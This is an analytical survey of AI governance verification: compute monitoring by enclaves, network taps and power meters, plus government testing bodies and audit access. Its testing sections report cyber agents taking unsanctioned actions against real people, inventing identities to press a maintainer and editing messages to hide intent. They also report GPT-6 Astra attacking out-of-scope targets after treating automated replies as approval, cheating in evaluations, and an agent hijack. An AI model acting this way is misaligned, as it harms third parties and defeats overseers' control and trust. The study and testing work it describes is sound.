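Recomputation would be less necessary if the chips could provide evidence about the original run. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the hardware signs its reports with a key that the manufacturer built into it. An enclave could in principle confirm that a run stayed below a compute threshold, or that the developer carried out a particular safety test, without revealing the model.

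Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the H100 already has such a key, accepts only signed firmware and can produce attestation reports. He considers the lack of support for multi-GPU jobs the main limit, since leading developers train on thousands of GPUs. His source for that dates from 2025, and the hardware has since improved. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin Platform* advertises protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes the system as the first to protect both the processors and the links between them at that scale.

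A rack is still much smaller than a training cluster. The 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 228 such racks. In June 2026 the notice for an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) mentioned a solution for several machines, but still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. An inspector would need an unbroken chain of signed statements covering every rack in the run, and assurance that the developer had no other racks.

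The enclaves also serve a different purpose from inspection, since Nvidia sells them to customers who do not want a cloud company to read their data. In an inspection, the suspect may own the building and have years of undisturbed access to the chips. Ansari cites a RAND report that found the existing features do not protect a GPU from physical attack, and notes that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in older enclaves on ordinary processors. A rival state might also suspect the manufacturer of leaving itself a back door.

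*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor designed for inspection. This "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, monitor the data going in and out, and issue signed receipts for what the chip did. Software on the device could link the receipts to trace how a finished model was produced, and release only the conclusion. Petrie and colleagues concede that they have not solved how to ensure the receipts cover all the compute that contributed to a model. Ansari reports their estimate that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

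A simpler idea is to count operations on the chip. H100s already contain performance counters that could do this, but they were designed for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari also describes a design with 10,000 small security circuits per chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the obstacle. But Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per circuit is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks.

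### Taps on the network

To avoid relying on any processor that both sides have to trust, Cankaya and colleagues would place a "Secure Gateway Device" on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, where software reruns the declared work to check whether it produced that data.

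Each side needs to know that the other does not control the device. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give the developer a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also substitutes random numbers for parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. Both sides generate these numbers together by committing to secret values, then revealing and combining them, so neither can choose the outcome. The inspector can then check the device's output against the agreed numbers.

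The sampling formula also applies to the stored records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 random hashes would reveal misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, no matter how much traffic the data centre handles.

The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training itself. This would be enough if the developer needed the model elsewhere, but not if it could use the model inside. In the worst case the paper considers, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, because inspectors cannot yet verify every detail of a model's output. Making computations exactly repeatable would close most of that gap. The design also requires guards or sensors to ensure there is no other way to communicate with the data centre.

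Nobody has yet tested the complete design on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and companies already use most of its components for other purposes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar combination of network taps, isolated recomputation and random sampling.

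### Tests of power measurement

Researchers have tested power measurement more than any other method. The chip's own readings are convenient but pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspector would prefer to use their own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

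They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, or at least 98% with an additional rule. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would make a large secret run much more expensive.

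A classifier of this kind may miss a disguise that nobody has anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained his software only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

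One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and inspectors could combine signals from many chips, but a test on one GPU is still weak evidence of how the method would perform on a cluster. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

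Kimpson's method depends on the recordings of permitted work. When he left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. If the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training and show no sign of a problem. Inspectors can catch some of these failures, but not all, by testing the monitor with work they know to be training.

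A meter on each GPU would also be hard to install in a large data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter for the whole facility would be enough. During training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same cycle. In simulations, a method based on this pattern found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

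These results come from simulated power data, and the method detects a regular rhythm that other kinds of work can also produce. Still, they begin to address Ansari's April 2026 complaint that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Power meters cannot show whether the training was permitted, so an agreement that allows some training would still need transcripts, enclaves or taps to show what the developer trained.

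### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware, based on published work about each one. The table shows his ratings for the mechanisms that could help an inspector learn how chips were used.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections; cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; telling training from other work when the operator cooperates |
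| Near term, with engineering work | A register of chips; attestation with commercial enclaves; telling training from other work when the operator tries to hide it |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; enclaves secure enough for inspections; proof of training such as Shavit's; guarantee processors |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments approve it |

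The mechanisms in the top row mostly suit a regulator dealing with a company that wants to obey the law. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a way of counting operations on chips, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, because data centres replace their hardware gradually. Even if work had started when he published his ratings, most of the world's chips would not have the feature before the end of 2031.

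Ansari argues that the hardware can deter most companies without being tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but would struggle to do so on thousands without leaving traces that inspectors could find. He is more worried that a state could tamper with chips during design or manufacture, which might affect a whole production line.

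No one has yet published a test in which experts attacked a complete inspection system in a working data centre. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes to run one within 18 months by installing such a system and paying a competent team to break it. The company already works on location checks and power readings, but would have to develop recomputation quickly. Its plan is a reasonable response to the present evidence, which consists mainly of tests that inventors ran on their own separate components.

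### Six layers and the chips nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several mechanisms at once, since each has gaps. It describes six layers, drawing on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters combined with recomputation. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is designed to verify compliance by itself, so that a violator would have to defeat all six.

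If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would have an 87.5% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some failures could coincide. A government that hid its project from all but a few loyal engineers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Flawed chips could undermine both the enclaves and any recomputation that used the same hardware. The human layers are available almost immediately.

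They are also the main defence against undeclared hardware. An inspector must establish that the developer described its declared work truthfully, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. Chip logs, taps and meters address only the first two, because inspectors can use them only at sites they know about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for the devices it proposes and warns that governments could continue an AI race in secret.

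The amount of hardware that a violator needs to hide depends on the rule. At 40% utilisation, about 1,600 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in six months. They would draw less than two megawatts, based on OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. They would also make up only about one ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's worldwide total for the end of 2025, so a chip register would have to be extraordinarily accurate to rule out a secret run of that size. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 160,000 chips and 180 megawatts, which would be much harder to conceal. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the detectability of large-scale AI development as one of the main reasons to focus on compute, and that argument is strongest for rules near the frontier.

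Shavit proposed starting the register at the chip factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors could count the chips as they left and record each later sale. The register would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by then, many of which lack the security features his scheme needs. He expected these older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. Newer chips can also go missing, as the Nvidia rack found in Shanghai shows.

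Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can match the largest clusters. If they can, satellite images and electricity records will become less useful for finding hidden training, and inspectors will depend more on the register and on people willing to talk.

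### More assurance, more exposure

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed to inspect the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. They never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

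Neither three nor seven inspections would have given much certainty if inspectors had chosen tremors at random. If 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one was a test, three inspections would have found it 6% of the time and seven 14%. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and even a small risk of discovery may deter a government. But the choice between three and seven was largely a political judgement about how much doubt each government could accept, and each extra visit was an opportunity to spy.

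The War on the Rocks article argues that AI inspections would face the same tradeoff. It considers an agreement under which China and the United States would declare large training runs in advance. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what work they do. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites serve its military. Missile silos were easier to inspect in this respect because they had one purpose and stood apart from ordinary industry, whereas a data centre may run chatbots while also serving scientists and intelligence analysts.

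Privacy-preserving technology is the usual reply. Lawfare explains that cryptography lets one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. Shavit's isolated cluster, Cankaya and colleagues' hashes and the guarantee processor's receipts are all meant to show an inspector whether the developer complied and little more. If they work, the United States and China could check each other's compliance without relying on trust or opening their laboratories.

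Full cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for large training runs, so in practice most designs depend on a physical facility that both sides trust. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) agree that, in principle, such a facility need not reveal anything, but warn that it could be difficult to secure and that the data inside might be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons.

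Privacy technology also protects the content of a job better than the pattern of jobs. A year of "yes" answers could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments and when its machines fail, even if no single answer reveals anything about a model. The War on the Rocks article adds that AI will make such inferences easier, and that a government must consider what its rival could learn from stored records with future systems. It proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The optical splitters in Cankaya and colleagues' design would partly provide this by letting a developer see everything the inspector receives, but they cannot control what the inspector infers from it. The article treats filterability against a determined state as unproven.

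A lower standard of proof would ease the problem. Shavit suggests, based on the history of arms control, that the strictest possible checks may be of limited use because they may make countries less likely to comply. Two governments that mainly wanted to avoid surprises might accept a 70% chance of learning about a large run within a month. They would probably not if they thought one secret run could give a rival a permanent lead.

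### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In public, American officials have expressed more doubt than interest. When a reporter asked Vice President JD Vance in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Cankaya and colleagues quote his answer as a reason to build verification technology, which could address that fear. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, an article about events in June 2026, reported that the US government considered the tools too immature to support a treaty. It also said that China distrusted Western verification technology and pointed to the 2025 dispute over tracking Nvidia's chips. The article cites no official statement for either position, so it is weak evidence of what the two governments would accept in a negotiation.

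Both positions are understandable given the state of the technology. The American one matches Ansari's ratings, which put most of the mechanisms a treaty would need in the research stage. Cankaya and colleagues and MIRI propose designs that would not require China to trust an American chip, and China's suspicion is a reason to prefer them. China might also gain from accepting inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax some of its export bans if it could verify how buyers used the chips. American companies could then sell more chips, but each sale would add to the hardware that inspectors had to watch.

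## From 2023: government testing bodies and their access to models

Chip logs and power meters can show how a developer used its hardware, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should learn to measure AI themselves, two years before any government had an institute to test models. Facial recognition and convincing fake videos had surprised governments, although researchers had worked on both for years.

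One of Whittlestone and Clark's examples was a 2019 study by NIST, the American standards agency, which tested more than 100 facial recognition systems and found that they performed unequally across demographic groups. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously and to track who controls the talent, data and computing power behind AI progress. This scrutiny would extend to Clark's own employer, Anthropic. They warned that if governments did not do this work, companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

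They asked for little access. According to a footnote, governments would seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get. The institutes that governments later founded have had much more access, testing models before release and with some safeguards switched off.

### Two institutes without powers of their own

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a research organisation within the science department. Its directors can brief the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, but no Act of Parliament entitles AISI to access models.

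The American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, when the government told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to the innovation-policy organisation SSTI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's page on the center describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The US Department of Commerce has also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it may hesitate to publish a finding that would give a foreign regulator a reason to act.

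The American body gets about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at about $80 million. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has grown since. It has reserved capacity on Britain's public supercomputers. Current staff numbers, and the computing power the American body can use, are harder to establish.

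A government can quickly reorganise a testing body that has no founding law. In October 2026 The Information reported that three senior officials from the American centre would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two White House officials had already been helping to manage the centre for six months. The move could give the testers more influence over policy, but it would bring them closer to politicians who may want a particular test result.

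### What developers hand over

The UK government has agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. Microsoft began a partnership with the institute in May 2026. The British and American bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. They can test open-weight models without such agreements. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

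AISI cannot test every system. In 2024 it said it focused on those likely to match or surpass the best available. One way it identified them was to use training compute as a proxy for capability, citing the "scaling laws" that relate the two. Heim and Koessler also recommend that regulators use training compute as a first filter.

Government testing can help a developer find security flaws. CAISI, the American body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker at first because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's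 computer and impersonate the user on other websites. Finding it took knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI. AISI similarly argues that state testers can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack.

The public cannot see which models a developer declined to share, how long the testers had each one, or what the developer could ask them to leave out of a publication. As of late October 2026, no title on AISI's blog named a model from Meta or xAI, but this does not establish that either company refused to share one.

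### The first network range

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI agent to attack. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.) One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished it too, in 2 of 10.

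These results show that the attack is possible, but not which model is better at it. A model with a true success rate between about 7% and 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. AISI has also described the network as small and weakly defended, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run company.

A model's score also depends on how much compute the tester allows. AISI found in 2026 that standard evaluations limit the compute an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the model appears. A public body that cannot afford long runs may therefore underestimate a model's capabilities even with full access.

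### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI compared an existing range with a new one, running seven models 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. It was allowed to do this because it is a trusted testing partner. It also gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. With one of those two actions, it made a server carrying attack code reachable from the public internet, though OpenAI says the setup did not work.

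In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

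AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. AISI partly agrees, conceding that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Errors in some of its prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. But these errors do not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

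### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then built a safer test for the same kind of behaviour and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the real target uses. None of Astra's commands reached a real computer. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, read each command and wrote a plausible response, as if it were the network, GitHub or a human maintainer.

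AISI used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with up to 200 turns per run. In a typical scenario, the agent had to read a protected file on a server. It received a list of the networks it was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. It also received a summary of its earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Long-running agents often work from such summaries because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. The summary did not suggest a supply-chain attack.

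Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates may be underestimates because some runs ended while the agent was still struggling to create a fake account. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios but expects that model's result to be representative.

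OpenAI also let the testers read Astra's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting. This gray-box access revealed things that outputs alone would not have shown. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early tests, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written the message. Sometimes it attacked a target it had itself classified as out of scope.

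In the same ten scenarios, AISI added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI could use that finding straight away, although a failure rate of 8% under explicit instructions is still high for an agent with internet access. The 26 of 50 is not comparable with the overall 29.2%, because AISI chose these scenarios for their tendency to produce attacks.

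The main doubt is whether Astra behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. It often said that it did, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. AISI had made the simulation more realistic after earlier tests. Some of those tests had contributed to OpenAI's published safety documentation. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion only partly excuses the behaviour. Astra attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. For example, it called a file fingerprint fake for having 63 characters, but the fingerprint had 64. Breaking the rules of a test is also a failure to follow instructions, whether or not the setting is real.

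The result applies to the model without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. It is good evidence that the classifiers and other controls outside the model matter, but weaker evidence of how often a customer's agent would attempt such an attack.

### When consent runs out

Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations in July 2026, as it described the next month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had reason to be careful. In July it also disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own tests, after someone mistakenly left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet. But a company could also stop tests for a worse reason, such as an embarrassing result before a product launch, and a testing body without legal powers could do no more about that than about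 a precautionary halt.

The European Commission does have such powers, under three articles of the EU's AI Act that it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance | It must state the purpose and set a deadline |
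| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To demand measures against a systemic risk, its evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |

Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface that customers' programs use, or through other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article does not mention the model's parameters or a version with its safeguards removed, so the Commission would have to argue that these count as appropriate technical means. The Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert. A developer that refuses access, or gives false information under Article 91, risks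 the same fines as one that breaks the Act's reporting duties.

No formal request under these articles appears to be public. The Commission may have made none in the first few months, or it may have made some in confidence. The Act also lets the Commission's AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a formal request, which could settle many questions.

The Commission's powers are weakest before release, when AISI has done some of its most useful work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission can require early notice of a large training run, but it probably could not have required OpenAI to allow the testing that AISI did on Astra before release. AISI could not have delayed the release if OpenAI had ignored its results.

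Compulsion may also make developers less cooperative. Testing can require their help, as when OpenAI had to set up a version of Astra with its classifiers off and its reasoning visible. A developer under legal pressure might supply only the minimum and have its lawyers read every question. But a legal power can improve voluntary talks even if nobody uses it, because developers know the government could use it if they refuse. Britain and the United States have no such power.

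The British and US governments still rely mainly on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks and offered companies AISI's help with evaluations, but he did not announce a duty to accept it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The US government has obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies on testing and external audits, and a new White House task force has 120 days to recommend more, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Some developers want legislation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles that included testing, auditing and independent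 evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

### Keeping the tests secure and up to date

A testing body that held a model's parameters would be an obvious target for thieves. AISI avoided that risk with Astra by using the model through an endpoint, a connection to OpenAI's own machines, so a thief who broke into AISI would not have found the parameters. Stolen login details could still have given a thief access to a powerful model with no cyber filter.

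Test systems can also reveal more than their operators intend. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Developers have begun to set conditions in response to such risks. OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for the more dangerous work. These controls are sensible, but they also give the company a say in how its models are tested.

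AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Tighter controls make tests somewhat less realistic. Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents it from attacking a real maintainer, but also keeps testers from seeing whether it would. The simulation used for Astra avoids the danger, but gives the model grounds to treat everything it sees as possibly fake.

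By December 2026, models were solving AISI's tests faster than it could build them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

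Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended, though no login details. The tests took place without internet access and with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. They therefore show what an attacker with an unfiltered model might do after gaining some access to a network, but not that the attacker could get that far or evade a capable security team, as an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

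A successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, so twelve would cost about $2,000. Five months of skilled staff time cost far more, and AISI will need as much again for the next range. Its staff also have to review what the agents did, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute's budget is large enough for this kind of work, but a body with $10 million a year would struggle to do it in several fields at once. The American centre's budget looks much too small if it is to judge models from most of the world's leading developers.

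More money would not settle the hardest scientific question, which is whether current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI told Burnham in a letter that "there is no reliable evidence" they will be. The Astra test looked for a failure that had already occurred in other models. Souly and colleagues think it very unlikely that they found every kind of bad behaviour in the model.

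### Models that do research inside the company

A test before release may come too late if a developer has already used the model for months to help build its successor. Tim Fist, a co-author of the 2024 proposal on oversight by cloud providers, and Saif Khan want governments to know more about this internal work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that companies disclose how well AI can do particular research tasks, how far they have automated their own research, and how they manage the risks. It also recommends that companies publish more of the science behind AI progress and the documents that set out how their models should behave.

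They would leave most of this to voluntary disclosure. They note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data as recently as 2020, and they hope employees and industry groups can revive that practice. They would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the rules for model behaviour. They are cautious because they are unsure whether automated research will prove dangerous and because they fear badly designed regulation. They also report that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. This is a weakness in their proposal, since competition gives each company a reason to let the others go first.

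Two bills in Congress would go further on risks. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they decide whether to use a model internally. It would also require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research.

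These reports would be mandatory, whereas the government currently learns about internal models mostly when companies choose to tell it. But a summary would reflect only the developer's own judgement, and neither reporting duty would let officials run the model. To check a company's claim that people still direct most of its research, the Commerce Department would need either records of how much compute the company's AI agents use and who assigns their work, or the right to test its internal models.

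## From 2024: outside auditors and how much access, data and compute they need

Government offices and private firms that audit a developer's models have to decide what to ask the developer for. Miles Brundage and his co-authors called for third-party audits in 2020, but for several years outside assessors could do little more than send leading models questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit was impossible with so little access.

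### What an auditor misses from outside

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for rare failures, such as a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a secret trigger. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

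White-box access gives the auditor better tools. Gradients show how a small change to the input would alter the output, so software can search for harmful inputs systematically. Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, can help the auditor explain how the model reached an answer. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model has but does not normally display. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. With these, an auditor can trace a fault back to a dataset or a decision.

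Auditors do not need their own copy of a model's parameters, which developers worry could be stolen. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for source code, which reveals little about what a trained model has learned, than for parameters and activations.

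In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams with different access search a model for an objective that the researchers had hidden in it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but with so few teams, differences in skill could explain part of the result. The test also doesn't show whether the parameters or the training data mattered more. Goyal and colleagues cite another study that found only a weak advantage for lie detectors with white-box access.

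### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The terms black-box, gray-box and white-box describe only how much of the model an auditor can see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also consider how much the developer explains and how long evaluators have. They wanted to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but none of these is described in technical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe correspond to them.

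| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Gray-box | Substantial | A release with much greater capabilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

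Researchers define these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues still count it as black-box access when auditors can read the model's chain of thought or use a version without refusals or filters. By that definition, AISI had only black-box access when it tested GPT-6 Astra, even though it could read the model's reasoning. Audit reports are therefore more useful when they list exactly what the auditors could do, rather than giving only a label.

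Time can limit an evaluation as much as access does. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with more than 20 working days could design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that failed and run them again. Rushed evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or report one that the model does not have.

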